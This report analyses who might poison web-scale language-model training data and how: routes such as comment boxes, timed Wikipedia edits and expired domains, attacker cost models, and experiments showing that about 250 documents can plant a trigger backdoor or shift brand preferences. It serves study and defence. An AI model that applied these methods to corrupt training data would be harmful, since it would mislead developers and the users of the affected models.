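# Who would corrupt web-scale training data, and which defences fit each kind of attacker

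## How public web text becomes training data and how it can be corrupted

Data poisoning means planting text in a language model's training data to change how the model behaves. A language model is a program that predicts the next fragment of a text. Most of its knowledge comes from its pretraining corpus, which contains trillions of words, mostly from the public web. Almost anyone can publish on the web, and developers can read only a tiny fraction of the text their crawlers collect. A stranger with a website or a Wikipedia account therefore has some chance, usually small, of getting text into the next model's training data.

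Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) observed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that a very large literature covers the damage attackers could do, assuming they already have access to the data. They knew of no real case in which someone had poisoned a web-scale dataset. This leaves open who would do so and what would stop them.

*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) found that some researchers use "poisoning" only for tampering with training data, while others include tampering with the training procedure, which the review calls "model poisoning". Model poisoning requires access to the developer's code or the ability to hand someone a finished model, so a person who only writes on the web cannot do it.

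### From web page to model

Before a web page can reach a model, a crawler, a program that follows links and saves copies of what it finds, has to copy it. For many corpora that crawler belongs to Common Crawl, a nonprofit that Gil Elbaz founded in 2007 and that has released monthly crawls since 2013, according to Search Engine World's *What is the Common Crawl Database*. *CORTEX* (2026), a paper on organising web corpora, notes that anyone may use the archive for free, including for commercial purposes. The October 2026 crawl holds 2.16 billion pages, by Common Crawl's own count. Based on figures in Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), the August crawl took two weeks and covered 40.2 million hosts, and about a third of its pages were at addresses the crawler had never visited before. A new page can therefore get in quickly, though each crawl is only a sample of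 the web and may miss it.

Common Crawl saves a page as the server sends it, before any scripts run, which affects who can plant text in the archive. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found that the raw page generally contains readers' comments as plain text, whereas automated advertisements load later and leave only empty placeholders.

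Most companies keep the next steps a trade secret. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, publishes its whole procedure. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the laboratory processed 104 Common Crawl releases up to the end of 2024. Commercial pipelines may differ in what they crawl and how strictly they filter, but the steps are standard.

The first step is extraction, in which software strips out menus, buttons and code and keeps what looks like the page's text. How much it keeps depends heavily on the tool. In *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025), taking all the text on each page gave about 100 billion tokens (word fragments) per crawl, while a tool that looks for the main text gave 45 billion. Extraction will keep the pruning advice but may drop the comments.

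The Olmo 3 pipeline then applies simple rules to discard pages that come from blocklisted addresses, are too short or too long, are full of symbols or repetition, or contain common spam phrases. It also uses a small classifier to identify each page's language and discards those that are not in English. Language filtering alone can remove most documents. In the pipeline that *FineWeb2* (2025) took as its starting point, only about 40% of Common Crawl documents passed the English threshold.

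Next, the pipeline removes duplicates. The archive holds many copies of the same page because the crawler revisits pages and sites copy one another. The pipeline first deletes exact copies, then keeps only the most recently crawled page from each cluster of near-identical pages, and finally trims passages that recur across documents. Someone who posts the same article on a thousand sites will usually end up with one copy in the corpus.

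| Stage in the Olmo 3 pipeline | Web documents left |
|---|---|
| Page captures in 104 crawls | 252.6 billion |
| After rules and language filter | 38.8 billion |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After trimming of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| Sampled into the final training mix | 3.15 billion |

About one capture in eighty reaches the final dataset. A distinct page has better odds, because many of the discarded captures were copies of text that was kept.

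The last step in the table depends on a quality score. The Olmo team trained a classifier to recognise text that resembles clear answers to questions, sorted the corpus into 24 topics with 20 quality levels each, and sampled more heavily from the higher levels. In one illustrative setting, the worst 40% of a topic drops out and the best 5% appears seven times. A well-written page on apple trees may therefore appear several times in the training data, but the classifier cannot check whether its advice is true. Graf and colleagues point out that such filters work on whole documents and were not designed to detect planted text. How much planted text gets through has to be measured, and a later section discusses this.

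During pretraining, the model tries to predict each next token in the corpus. After each batch, the training software uses the model's errors to slightly adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Nothing in the finished weights is labelled with the page it came from. Ettinger and colleagues trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, about three quarters of them from Common Crawl. They then trained on a further 100 billion tokens of selected material, heavy on mathematics, code and question-answering, with some of the better web pages mixed back in.

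The result, a base model, continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant by training it on example conversations, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and then with rewards for good results. Developers select or generate most of this material, so an outsider has much less chance of writing any of it. Post-training can also weaken what an outsider planted earlier, though how much varies considerably between experiments.

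### Where an outsider can write

The most obvious place for an attacker to plant corrupted text is their own website. They control every word and can leave the page up for years, but it has to be selected for the training corpus without the benefit of another site's reputation.

Wikipedia supplies only 0.04% of the tokens in the Olmo 3 mix, but developers deliberately include it as a source they trust. Carlini and colleagues report that editors revert vandalism within minutes on average. However, developers usually download a periodic snapshot of the encyclopedia, and if a bad edit is live when the snapshot captures that article, it stays in the copy even after editors revert it. The Wikipedia text in Olmo 3 dates from March 2023.

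Forum posts can enter training data as ordinary web pages collected by a crawler, or as exercises that developers make from them. Question-and-answer pairs made from Reddit, for example, make up 5.9% of Olmo 3's second-stage training mix.

Comment boxes let people add text to web pages they don't own. Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 pages from a December 2025 crawl and detected comments on 3.4% of them. At that rate, a single crawl of two billion pages would include roughly 70 million with comments. Attackers could probably post on fewer of these, since a site may have defences against automated posting that do not show in the saved page.

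Attackers can also corrupt training data by buying expired domains. Some datasets, especially those that pair images with captions, list only the addresses of their contents, which each user must download afresh. If the owner of a listed domain lets it lapse, whoever buys it controls what later users download from it. Carlini and colleagues calculated that in 2023, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, a widely used collection. Common Crawl stores copies of the pages, which a domain's new owner cannot change, but the owner can put new text at the old address and wait for the next crawl.

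### What poisoning can aim at

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is in the model's input. For example, a model might answer every question normally, except that it replies in rhyme whenever the question contains a certain made-up word. The trigger can also be a style of sentence, as in some of the attacks Fendley and colleagues include. The normal behaviour matters as much to the attacker as the strange one, because a developer who tests the model without the trigger will see nothing wrong and have no reason to look further.

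Belief manipulation makes a model favour a claim, a brand or a political view in ordinary answers to anyone who asks, without a trigger. Graf and colleagues created a mild version in the laboratory. They wrote short exchanges that recommended Citroën over Renault for reasons such as comfort or reliability, and mixed small amounts of them into training text. They then checked whether the resulting models assigned higher probability to pro-Citroën sentences than to the same sentences with the names swapped. A driver choosing between the two brands would have no way of noticing this bias, though it might not lead to a worse choice.

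Degradation means making the model worse in general, for example by training it on enough nonsense about cooking to muddle its recipes. Degradation can overlap with backdoors. Graf and colleagues also consider an attacker who gets a model to produce gibberish in response to certain phrases, so that users can't get help with those topics. This attack aims to degrade the model, but it uses a trigger, as a backdoor does.

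### Text in the weights and text on the page

The text discussed so far changes a model's weights. Chatbots can also take in web pages through retrieval, which leaves the weights unchanged. The system searches the web while answering and adds the pages it finds to the model's input before the model writes its reply.

OpenAI runs one crawler, GPTBot, to collect training material and another, OAI-SearchBot, for ChatGPT's search feature. A third agent fetches pages when a user's question calls for them. A site owner can admit the search crawler and refuse the training one. If a site admits both, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both purposes, so one planted page can reach both the training data and ChatGPT's search, though at very different speeds.

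Retrieval can spread false text within a day, as BBC reporter Thomas Germain showed in February 2026. Germain spent twenty minutes writing a page on a personal site that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. The page put Germain first, citing a championship that does not exist. In less than 24 hours, Google's AI answers and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking, but Anthropic's Claude was not. A single page was enough because the subject was a data void, a topic with so little reliable text that a few planted pages dominate.

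Web text can take months or years to reach users through a trained model. The web text in Olmo 3 stops in December 2024, and Ettinger and colleagues published their report on it in December 2025. Training the larger model took about eight weeks of that year. Even a page that Common Crawl captured on the last possible day would have taken most of a year to reach a user, and a line in the March 2023 copy of Wikipedia would have taken more than two and a half years.

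The slow route lasts longer because deleting a page does not change a model already trained on it. The archived copy also remains, and developers reuse old collections. The Olmo team, for example, took its Wikipedia text from one of its own earlier corpora. Planted text can therefore reach models whose makers never visited the page. Further training may suppress an unwanted behaviour, but Graf and colleagues warn that fully removing it may require retraining from scratch, and someone would first have to find the documents that caused it.

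A retrieved falsehood lasts only while the page is up, the search engine ranks it, and no better source competes with it. The operator can block the page or rank it lower, and other people can publish something accurate. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* reports that Google soon stopped naming any journalist as a hot-dog champion, and that ChatGPT, when questioned further, responded that the story was fake and linked to coverage of the stunt. That coverage had probably helped to supply the accurate pages that were missing before.

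Most of the incidents that make the news are of this quick, reversible kind, though headlines often attribute them to training. Chatbots had the hot-dog story within a day because they had looked it up, whereas pretraining takes weeks. Yet the security writer Bruce Schneier posted the story under the title *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026), with the opening line "All it takes to poison AI training data is to create a website". Gizmodo likewise wrote of companies scraping the web and "feeding it into the model without any vetting".

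In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked sites, in 33% of answers to relevant questions. Many readers took this as proof of successful LLM grooming, the mass publication of propaganda in the hope that language models will absorb or cite it. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, put 13 prompts to four chatbots, repeatedly and from two countries. Only 5% of the 416 answers supported the false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site. Almost all the citations came in reply to narrow questions about details that mainstream outlets had not covered, as one would expect if a search found nothing better. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, an investigation of chatbots that surface Russian state media, also treats such gaps in coverage,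 known as data voids, as the likely target.

This is decent evidence about web search but only weak evidence about the models' weights. Alyukov and colleagues' *Additional methodological details appendix* (2025) explains that every chatbot in the audit had built-in web search and that its use was determined by the chatbot. The design therefore could not isolate what the models had learned in training, and Pravda text may have affected the weights slightly or not at all.

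Testing whether a chatbot learned a falsehood from planted pages in its training data would mean turning search off and putting the same questions to two similar models, one with training text recent enough to include the pages and one trained without them. Outsiders can rarely arrange this comparison. Without it, a chatbot that repeats the falsehood with search on may only have found the page, and one that repeats it with search off may have made it up.

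## What an attacker profile is and what motive predicts

Anyone who can edit a wiki or post a comment could try to plant text in a training corpus, but few people have a reason to. An attacker profile describes one kind of attacker who has a reason to, and covers their goal, target, budget, patience, need for secrecy and response to failure.

The goal is what the attacker ultimately wants, such as sales, laughs or a change in government policy. Changing a model is usually a means to that goal. The target is what the text must influence to achieve it, which could be human readers, a search engine's ranking, a chatbot's retrieval or a model's weights. A hotel owner who writes fake reviews for travellers targets readers, even if a crawler later copies the reviews into a corpus.

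An attacker's budget includes time and skill as well as money. Patience matters more here than in most crime, because planted text can take a year or more to reach users through a trained model. The need for secrecy varies widely. A protester may want credit for the attack, while a spy agency loses its backdoor once the developer learns of it.

How much a defence achieves depends on how the attacker responds to failure. *The Iterated Weakest Link*, an article on payment-card fraud, describes what happened after British shops and cash machines began checking the chips in bank cards. Fraudsters kept cloning British cards but withdrew the money abroad, at machines that didn't check the chips. The banks had not foreseen how fast they would move. A bored vandal who meets a similar obstacle may give up, so a defence that only diverts one attacker can stop another.

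### Threat models and lists of motives

Machine-learning papers usually describe the attacker in a threat model, a statement of what the attacker can do, knows and wants. Graf and colleagues, for instance, assume someone who can use the web like any other visitor or site owner and can run publicly released filtering tools, but who has no access to the developer's systems and does not know which pages the crawler will visit. This attacker wants either to influence the model's users or to make the model worse. These assumptions are enough to determine whether an attack is possible. But because they include the attacker's willingness to attack, they can't explain why anyone would spend weeks on a model that might not come out for a year.

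NIST (2025), the US standards agency, sorts attacks on machine learning by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. "Goals" here means types of damage. An attack can make a system unreliable or unavailable, make it produce the outputs the attacker wants (an "integrity violation"), or make it leak private information. The taxonomy also covers misuse for generative AI, according to a summary by the OECD, an intergovernmental body. A shoe company that makes a chatbot praise its shoes and a spy agency that makes a model write insecure code would both commit integrity violations, though they have little else in common.

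Security analysts have a vocabulary for attackers' motives. Organisations exchange intelligence about cyber threats in a standard language called STIX, and its latest text is OASIS's *STIX Version 2.1 Errata 01* (2025). *STIX 2.1 open vocabularies and enums*, a software file, lists the language's ten attack motivations: accidental, coercion, dominance, ideology, notoriety, organizational gain, personal gain, personal satisfaction, revenge and unpredictable. It also lists six levels of resources, from an individual to a government.

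STIX has separate fields for an attacker's primary motivation and for personal motivations that apply regardless of the organisation's goals, according to the documentation on MetaCPAN. This helps describe paid propaganda, where the government may act from ideology while the person writing it wants wages. But pkg.go.dev's *Package threatactor* quotes STIX as characterising attackers by their motives, capabilities, goals, sophistication, past activities, resources and role. This list omits patience, secrecy and response to failure, and without them it is hard to predict who would bother to corrupt training data.

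### What real attackers do

Real attackers rarely seem to use the methods that researchers study. In the slides for a 2023 talk, Carlini and colleagues contrasted about 6,000 papers on attacking machine learning with "almost no" real attacks.

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) looked for real attacks that used gradients, calculations of how small changes to an input would change a model's output. They found none in a public database of AI incidents. They then examined about 9,000 web pages that had left a security company's phishing detector uncertain in July 2022. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small sample of the rest, the team found decades-old tricks.

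Researchers also tend to leave out the attacker's time when they measure what an attack requires. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on the subject from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human effort. They also studied a 2021 contest to fool a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. A criminal in a hurry might well prefer the third-place team's approach.

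An incident database contains only attacks that someone noticed, so it would tend to omit successful backdoors. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they cannot prove their claim. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, repeats the claim but cites the same team, so it adds no independent evidence.

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) rates poisoning as unrealistic or impractical against the average company, largely because attackers have easier ways to get what they want. The ratings rest partly on the authors' judgement. They also assume that the company can check who labels its data and sign each item cryptographically, measures that are little help to a developer training on strangers' web pages.

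Raff and colleagues also left out manual attacks, such as the one on Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post racist messages. This omission matters for web text because web poisoners also write things for a machine to learn from. Overall, the evidence gives good reason to expect crude attacks, but it does not show that attacks will be rare.

### Why many possible attacks never happen

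Florêncio and Herley (2013), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, tried to explain why internet users suffer so little harm when they take so few precautions. In one survey they cite, 20% of people had used a pet's name or a significant date as a password. Yet by the estimates they give, criminals hijack the accounts of fewer than 5% of users each year. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Users vastly outnumber attackers, so most attackers have to go after people in bulk.
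2. An attacker can't tell in advance which people are easy to rob or worth robbing, and so has to pay the cost of attacking all of them.
3. The attack therefore has to pay on average, counting all the failures.
4. Attackers who want money abandon attacks that lose money, or that earn less than some other attack would.

It follows that an attack can be easy, work against some people and still never happen.

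Florêncio and Herley consider an attack on people who use their dog's name as a bank password. They suppose that 1% of users do this, that a script can find the dog's name for 1% of users, and that it can find the bank username for 1%. An attacker then gets into one account for every million people attacked. If a hundred attackers have the same idea, they all get into the same accounts and have to share the money. With $100 in each account, each attacker's share is about a ten-thousandth of a cent per person attacked.

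The second premise carries over well to web poisoning, since an attacker has to write every page without knowing which ones a crawler will copy and a developer will then keep. The first premise fits less well. There are only a few major corpora, and poisoning one could affect everyone who uses the models trained on it, so a single success could be worth far more than a bank account. Sharing also works differently. People who post nonsense to make a model worse help each other, while two boot companies compete because only one can be a chatbot's first recommendation.

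Herley's later article *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* adds that getting access to something is different from making money from it. By one estimate it cites, a network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners just $2.7 million. Similarly, a marketer who gets text into a model's weights makes money only if the model names the product and a customer buys it.

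Neither work includes observations of attackers deciding against an attack. Florêncio and Herley infer those decisions from incentives and the low rate of harm, but the rate may have been low partly because criminals had not yet thought of some attacks or learned to automate them. Herley calls cost the main limit on attackers' effort. If he is right, some attacks that were unprofitable a decade ago may be profitable now, because language models can write plausible pages for almost nothing.

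### The condition for attacking

The same reasoning gives a condition for a single attacker. The chance of success times its value, discounted for delay, has to be greater than the cost plus the expected penalty:

p × V / (1 + r)^t > C + q × F

Here p is the chance of success, V is what success is worth, and t is the delay in years. The discount rate r measures impatience. At a rate of 20%, $120 next year is worth $100 today. C is the cost of the attack, q is the chance of punishment, and F is the harm the punishment would do to the attacker.

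Suppose a marketer wants chatbots to recommend a brand of hiking boots. The marketer could write pages for chatbots to retrieve now, or write many more pages in the hope of changing a model that comes out in a year. The second option would be worth more if it worked, because a change to the weights lasts longer. The figures below are invented for illustration. Either option carries a 5% chance that a search engine will penalise the company's website, which would cost the company $10,000.

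| Illustrative figures | Retrieval now | Training data, paying off in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 30% | 3% |
| Value of success | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Expected gain, discounted at 20% a year | $6,000 | $1,000 |
| Cost | $2,000 | $5,000 |
| Expected penalty | $500 | $500 |
| Net result | $3,500 gain | $4,500 loss |

The marketer should choose retrieval, mainly because poisoning the training data is so unlikely to succeed. Discounting matters much less, since it only lowers the expected gain from training data from $1,200 to $1,000. The chance of success would have to rise from 3% to 16.5% for the marketer to break even. Even at 20%, poisoning the training data would earn about $1,200, so a marketer who could afford only one campaign would still choose retrieval.

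Delay does more harm by depriving the marketer of feedback. A marketer who writes pages for chatbots to retrieve can question the chatbots a week later and rewrite the pages that failed. One who targets training data waits a year and then can't easily tell whether the pages affected the result.

The conclusion could change if the training attack cost less. If a language model wrote the pages and cut the cost from $5,000 to $400, the attack would make a profit of $100. A marketer who would never pay to poison a training corpus might still do so at no extra cost, because pages written for retrieval can end up in a corpus too. A 1% chance of changing the next model would be worth another $333 to the marketer.

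### Attackers who do not want money

One objection is that many people who plant text do not seek profit. Florêncio and Herley accept this limit, and their model excludes attackers motivated by revenge, curiosity or fame, as well as those who value a target for more than its economic worth. In a later article, Herley leaves open which targets are most at risk from such people.

The condition can still apply, but its terms change. For amusement, it needs a new term, B, for the pleasure of the attack itself:

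B + p × V / (1 + r)^t > C + q × F

If B is greater than the cost plus the expected penalty, the prankster will go ahead even with no chance of changing a model. The cost may be close to zero, because pranksters enjoy writing the joke. But they are likely to be impatient, since few people will wait a year to see a joke work. They should therefore prefer to target Wikipedia or retrieval, where they can see the result at once. Herley notes that a few screenshots are enough for an attacker who only wants recognition.

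Protesters also gain from the act itself, because it expresses their anger. If their aim is to make AI companies pay for scraping the web, they partly succeed when a company spends a million dollars filtering out every planted page, so filtering alone may do little to discourage them. Punishment can even help them if it brings publicity, which would reduce F or make it negative.

For a government, V is a political or military advantage, which is hard to price. A government may have a low discount rate and a large budget, and foreign courts can rarely punish its staff, though exposure can embarrass it. It still has to choose how to spend its money, and an official who can reach more people through social media has little reason to spend it on corrupting training data instead. The people doing the work may have different incentives. A contractor who is paid per article earns the fee whether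 or not any model changes, and will keep writing as long as the client keeps paying.

Anyone can make the condition fit any behaviour by inventing a large enough B after the fact, so it is useful only if the motive also predicts something else that can be checked. For example, it might predict that people who want laughs will boast about their successes, and that people who want sales will stop paying for a method that brings in no customers.

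### Intent and effect in hard cases

STIX defines threat actors as people or groups "believed to be operating with malicious intent", yet its list of motivations includes "accidental". Web text can change a model whether or not its author meant it to, so it helps to separate the author's intent from the text's effect. For the purposes of a profile, an attacker is someone who writes or places text to change an AI system's answers, and who relies on the system's developer not knowing where the text came from or why it was put there. This includes people whose text never reaches a model, but not a state broadcaster that writes openly for human readers, even if models pick up its views.

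Some brand campaigns written for chatbots are hard to classify under this definition. *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (Gray, 2026) quotes Robbie Fordyce, a media researcher at Monash University, as saying that "it might be poisoning, or it might be a brand campaign", depending on one's perspective. A boot company that publishes the weight and materials of its boots so that chatbots will get them right is not an attacker, because the page is just as useful to a developer who knows who wrote it. If the company publishes fifty reviews by hikers who don't exist, it is attacking the system, but this is data poisoning only if the company is aiming at training data, and many such campaigns aim at retrieval. The definition doesn't settle whether an article that discloses its sponsor in small print is an attack.

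Satire can mislead an AI system without its writer intending to. If a humour site reports that pigeons now need a licence to perch on public buildings, and a chatbot repeats this as law, the writer meant to amuse readers and has attacked nobody. In a case Gray describes that looks similar, Reddit posts announced that Donald Trump had died of rabies after a bite from the vice president, whose age one post gave as 205, and the search engine DuckDuckGo's AI summary repeated the death as fact. The posts read like satire, but Gray reports that they were part of a coordinated effort to mislead AI systems, which makes them an attack, though the text alone would not have shown this. Gray writes that the model "absorbed" the story, but the error appeared within weeks of the supposed death and then went away, so it more likely came from retrieval than from training.

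Only some researchers' demonstrations meet the definition. Thomas Germain's hot-dog page does, because it was a deliberate falsehood meant to change chatbots' answers. But Germain wanted a news story and revealed the trick once it had worked, which a marketer would not do. Carlini bought some of the expired domains that image datasets still listed. The slides show a server script that returns an error page unless someone switches on a setting for whether Carlini feels evil that day. Carlini had the capability but not the intent, so was not an attacker. A threat model based only on capabilities would put Carlini in the same category as a criminal who had bought the same domains.

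Intent determines which defences can work. A filter that catches a false page works regardless of who wrote it or why. But penalties and measures that make attacks less rewarding can only influence people who are trying to change a model, so they would not affect the humour writer.

The table below shows what each group's motive would lead one to expect. The rows are in no order of importance.

| Profile | Goal | Main target | Budget | Patience | Need for secrecy | After failing |
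|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia vandals and hoaxers | Amusement or attention | Readers | Spare time | Low for vandals, higher for hoaxers | Low for vandals, high for hoaxers | Try again or lose interest |
| Protesters and pranksters | Make models fail, or get a laugh | Retrieval or weights | Spare time, sometimes pooled | Higher for protesters | Low, since publicity helps | Carry on while the act itself is satisfying |
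| Spammers and marketers | Sales | Search engines and retrieval | Limited by expected profit | Weeks or months | Moderate, to hide who is paying | Switch to whatever pays better |
| Covert influence operations | Political influence | Readers, search engines and possibly models | An organisation's or a state's | Years | High, to hide the sponsor | Start again under new names |
| State media and others without intent to poison | Persuade or inform people | Readers | Varies, up to a state's | Years | Low | Carry on, having never aimed at a model |
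| Criminals seeking a backdoor | Money | Weights | Limited by expected profit | Months | Very high | Turn to an easier crime |
| Intelligence services seeking a backdoor | Spying or sabotage | Weights | A state's | Years | Very high | Try another way in |

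## How much planted text gets in and how much changes a model

An attacker who wants to change a model's weights has to get enough text into the training corpus, and most of what they post will never get there. If 100 documents would be enough and one in ten posted documents gets in, the attacker has to post 1,000. Since 2023, several teams have tried to measure how many documents are needed and what fraction gets in. Their figures apply to particular routes, models and planted behaviours, and combining them can easily make an attack look less difficult than it is.

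### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

Carlini and colleagues were the first to demonstrate in practice that an outsider could get material into web-scale datasets. For $60, they could have bought control of 0.01% of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of captioned images. To test whether such small shares matter, they replaced 1,000 images (0.00025%) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image model on it. The attack made the model mislabel a chosen picture 60% of the time.

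They then searched an older dataset of 3.3 million images for signs that someone had already done this, looking for domains that had new owners and now returned different pictures. They found one, owned by a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement. A similar search of LAION-400M found nothing. Six datasets now come with digital fingerprints that reveal swapped images, a defence discussed in a later section.

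Carlini and colleagues' other attack uses the Wikipedia snapshots that developers download. They found that an outsider can usually predict to within about half an hour when a snapshot will reach a given article. Roughly a third of the edits that editors undo stay up for more than an hour, so a well-timed edit has a fair chance of being included. They estimated from past edit records alone that an attacker could modify 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles in a snapshot. Most of the other language editions they studied were more exposed, the worst at 25.3%.

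The 6.5% figure is more useful as the chance that a single edit gets into a snapshot than as the share of Wikipedia an attacker could alter. Nobody is likely to alter that much, because it would mean editing hundreds of thousands of articles within a day or so, and the estimate ignores the edit limits and bans that Wikipedia would impose. Someone who cares about one article has at least a one-in-fifteen chance per snapshot, by the team's cautious estimate, and can try again at the next one.

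The effect on a model depends on how much of its training corpus comes from Wikipedia. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) multiplied the 6.5% by Wikipedia's 4.3% share of an earlier Olmo corpus and concluded that an attacker could poison up to 0.27% of that corpus. Wikipedia makes up only 0.04% of the Olmo 3 mix, so the same calculation gives 0.0026%. Both figures assume that attackers replace the entire text of every article they poison. An attacker who adds one false sentence to each would control far less of the corpus.

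### From a comment box to the corpus

Since nearly all of a modern corpus comes from the wider web, Graf and colleagues estimated the inclusion probability of a comment left on an ordinary web page. They posted nothing on real sites. They took saved pages from the December 2025 crawl, replaced the real comments with planted questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, and ran the pages through the extraction and filtering tools that the Olmo team had released. They then multiplied three probabilities:

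P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

The table below applies their survival rates to a million crawled pages.

| Stage | Share that survives | Pages left with a planted comment |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Simple rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% | 7,000 |
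| English-language filter | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| Quality filter | 47.1% | 1,300 |

Removing duplicates made no difference, and the wording of the comment seems to have made little. Pages with their original comments survived filtering 7.2% of the time, not much more often than pages with planted ones. Several rounds of rewriting by a language model did not significantly raise the planted comments' survival rate. This is probably because filtering applies to whole pages, so whether a short comment survives depends mostly on the article above it.

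The 0.13% is the chance for a page picked at random from the crawl, and most of those pages have no comments. For an attacker who posts only on pages with comments, the chance is about 4% (0.719 × 0.055). But only about 23% of those pages let people post without an account. The estimate also leaves out sites' own defences against spam and the chance that the crawler misses the page.

Buying advertisements fails as a way to plant text, even though anyone can buy one and have it appear on thousands of sites. Graf and colleagues found no text advertisement in about a million advertising slots in Common Crawl's saved pages, and 93% of the slots were the empty placeholders described earlier. They then reloaded 10,000 pages with a crawler that runs scripts, as some crawlers do. Most of the slots now filled, but three quarters of all slots held a sealed frame whose contents do not become part of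 the page's text. About 6% of slots added text to the page, but all of it was either topic links that Google generates or stray code. The study did not cover sponsored articles, which would not meet this obstacle because a site's owner publishes them as ordinary text.

### How much poison makes a backdoor

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch to test whether an attacker needs to supply a certain percentage of the corpus, as researchers used to assume. If that were true, larger models would be safer, because they train on more text and the attacker would have to supply more poison.

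The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the weights. Most trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, but the team also trained some of the smaller ones on half or double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each corpus. Each document opened with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then gibberish. The documents were meant to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and write normally otherwise.

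The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents and did not work with 100. The team measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. They judged that a rise of 50 after the trigger was enough for a visible breakdown, and the successful attacks produced rises of more than 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The poison rate therefore fell by a factor of more than 20 with no loss of effect.

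Souly and colleagues repeated the test with another behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. They resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model from the halfway point, with poisoned examples mixed in. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the text.

Both behaviours are crude, and a backdoor that makes a model write subtly insecure code might need more examples. The largest corpus in the experiment had 260 billion tokens, while Olmo 3 trained on up to 5.9 trillion. Applying the 250-document figure to Olmo 3 therefore means extrapolating by a further factor of about 23, roughly the range the experiment itself covered. Larger models may be easier to poison. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) found that larger models generally learned harmful behaviour faster, though its experiments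 poisoned the fine-tuning of finished models, and one model family showed the opposite trend.

Zhang and colleagues had earlier found a similar threshold, despite using different text and different measures of success. They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, and planted a gibberish backdoor at four poison rates from 0.1% to 0.0001%. The backdoor clearly worked at 0.001%, which is a million tokens, but not at 0.0001%, which is 100,000. Souly's team succeeded with 420,000 tokens and failed with about 170,000.

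### How much poison shifts a claim or a preference

Almost nothing else in a corpus mentions a backdoor's trigger, but text planted to manipulate a model's beliefs has to compete with whatever the corpus already contains about the subject. There is therefore no reason to expect both attacks to need the same amount of planted text.

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, replaced 0.001% of the tokens in The Pile, a popular training dataset, with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to propagate medical errors but matched clean models on the benchmarks that researchers routinely use for medical models. A developer relying on those tests would have missed the problem.

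Tangermann reports in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation* that Alber and colleagues generated 2,000 false articles about vaccines for $5. The articles supplied one million of 100 billion training tokens, and harmful content rose by 4.8%. That is a worrying result for so little text, but it falls well short of the headline's claim that "the whole thing becomes compromised". The $5 also covered only the writing. Alber and colleagues inserted the articles into the dataset themselves, whereas an outsider would have to publish many more and hope that enough got in.

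Zhang and colleagues planted preferences between products, such as HP printers over Epson ones, and false comparisons, such as Mont Blanc being taller than Everest. They tested the models on questions that were not in the poisoned text. Even after post-training, the poisoned models favoured the planted answers more often than clean models did. The team tested only a poison rate of 0.1%, but a marketer promoting one product might need far less. They wrote 100 such comparisons and appear to have put them all in the same models. If the poison was divided equally, each comparison had about a million tokens, or 0.001% of the corpus.

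Graf and colleagues varied the poison rate and the size of the model. Besides Citroën and Renault, they used Boeing and Airbus, and the vaccine makers Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair they wrote 60 short exchanges that favoured the first company, planted 40 of them repeatedly and kept 20 for testing. They trained models of five sizes on 40 tokens per parameter, then trained each on clean example conversations, the first stage of post-training. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added to the share of tests in which the model favoured the first company, before and after training on the clean conversations.

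| Parameters | Training tokens | 0.001% poison | 0.01% poison | 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 2.6 billion | 3.0, then 1.8 | 9.5, then 5.5 | 18.6, then 7.4 |
| 150 million | 6 billion | 4.7, then 3.1 | 16.0, then 5.3 | 20.1, then 5.6 |
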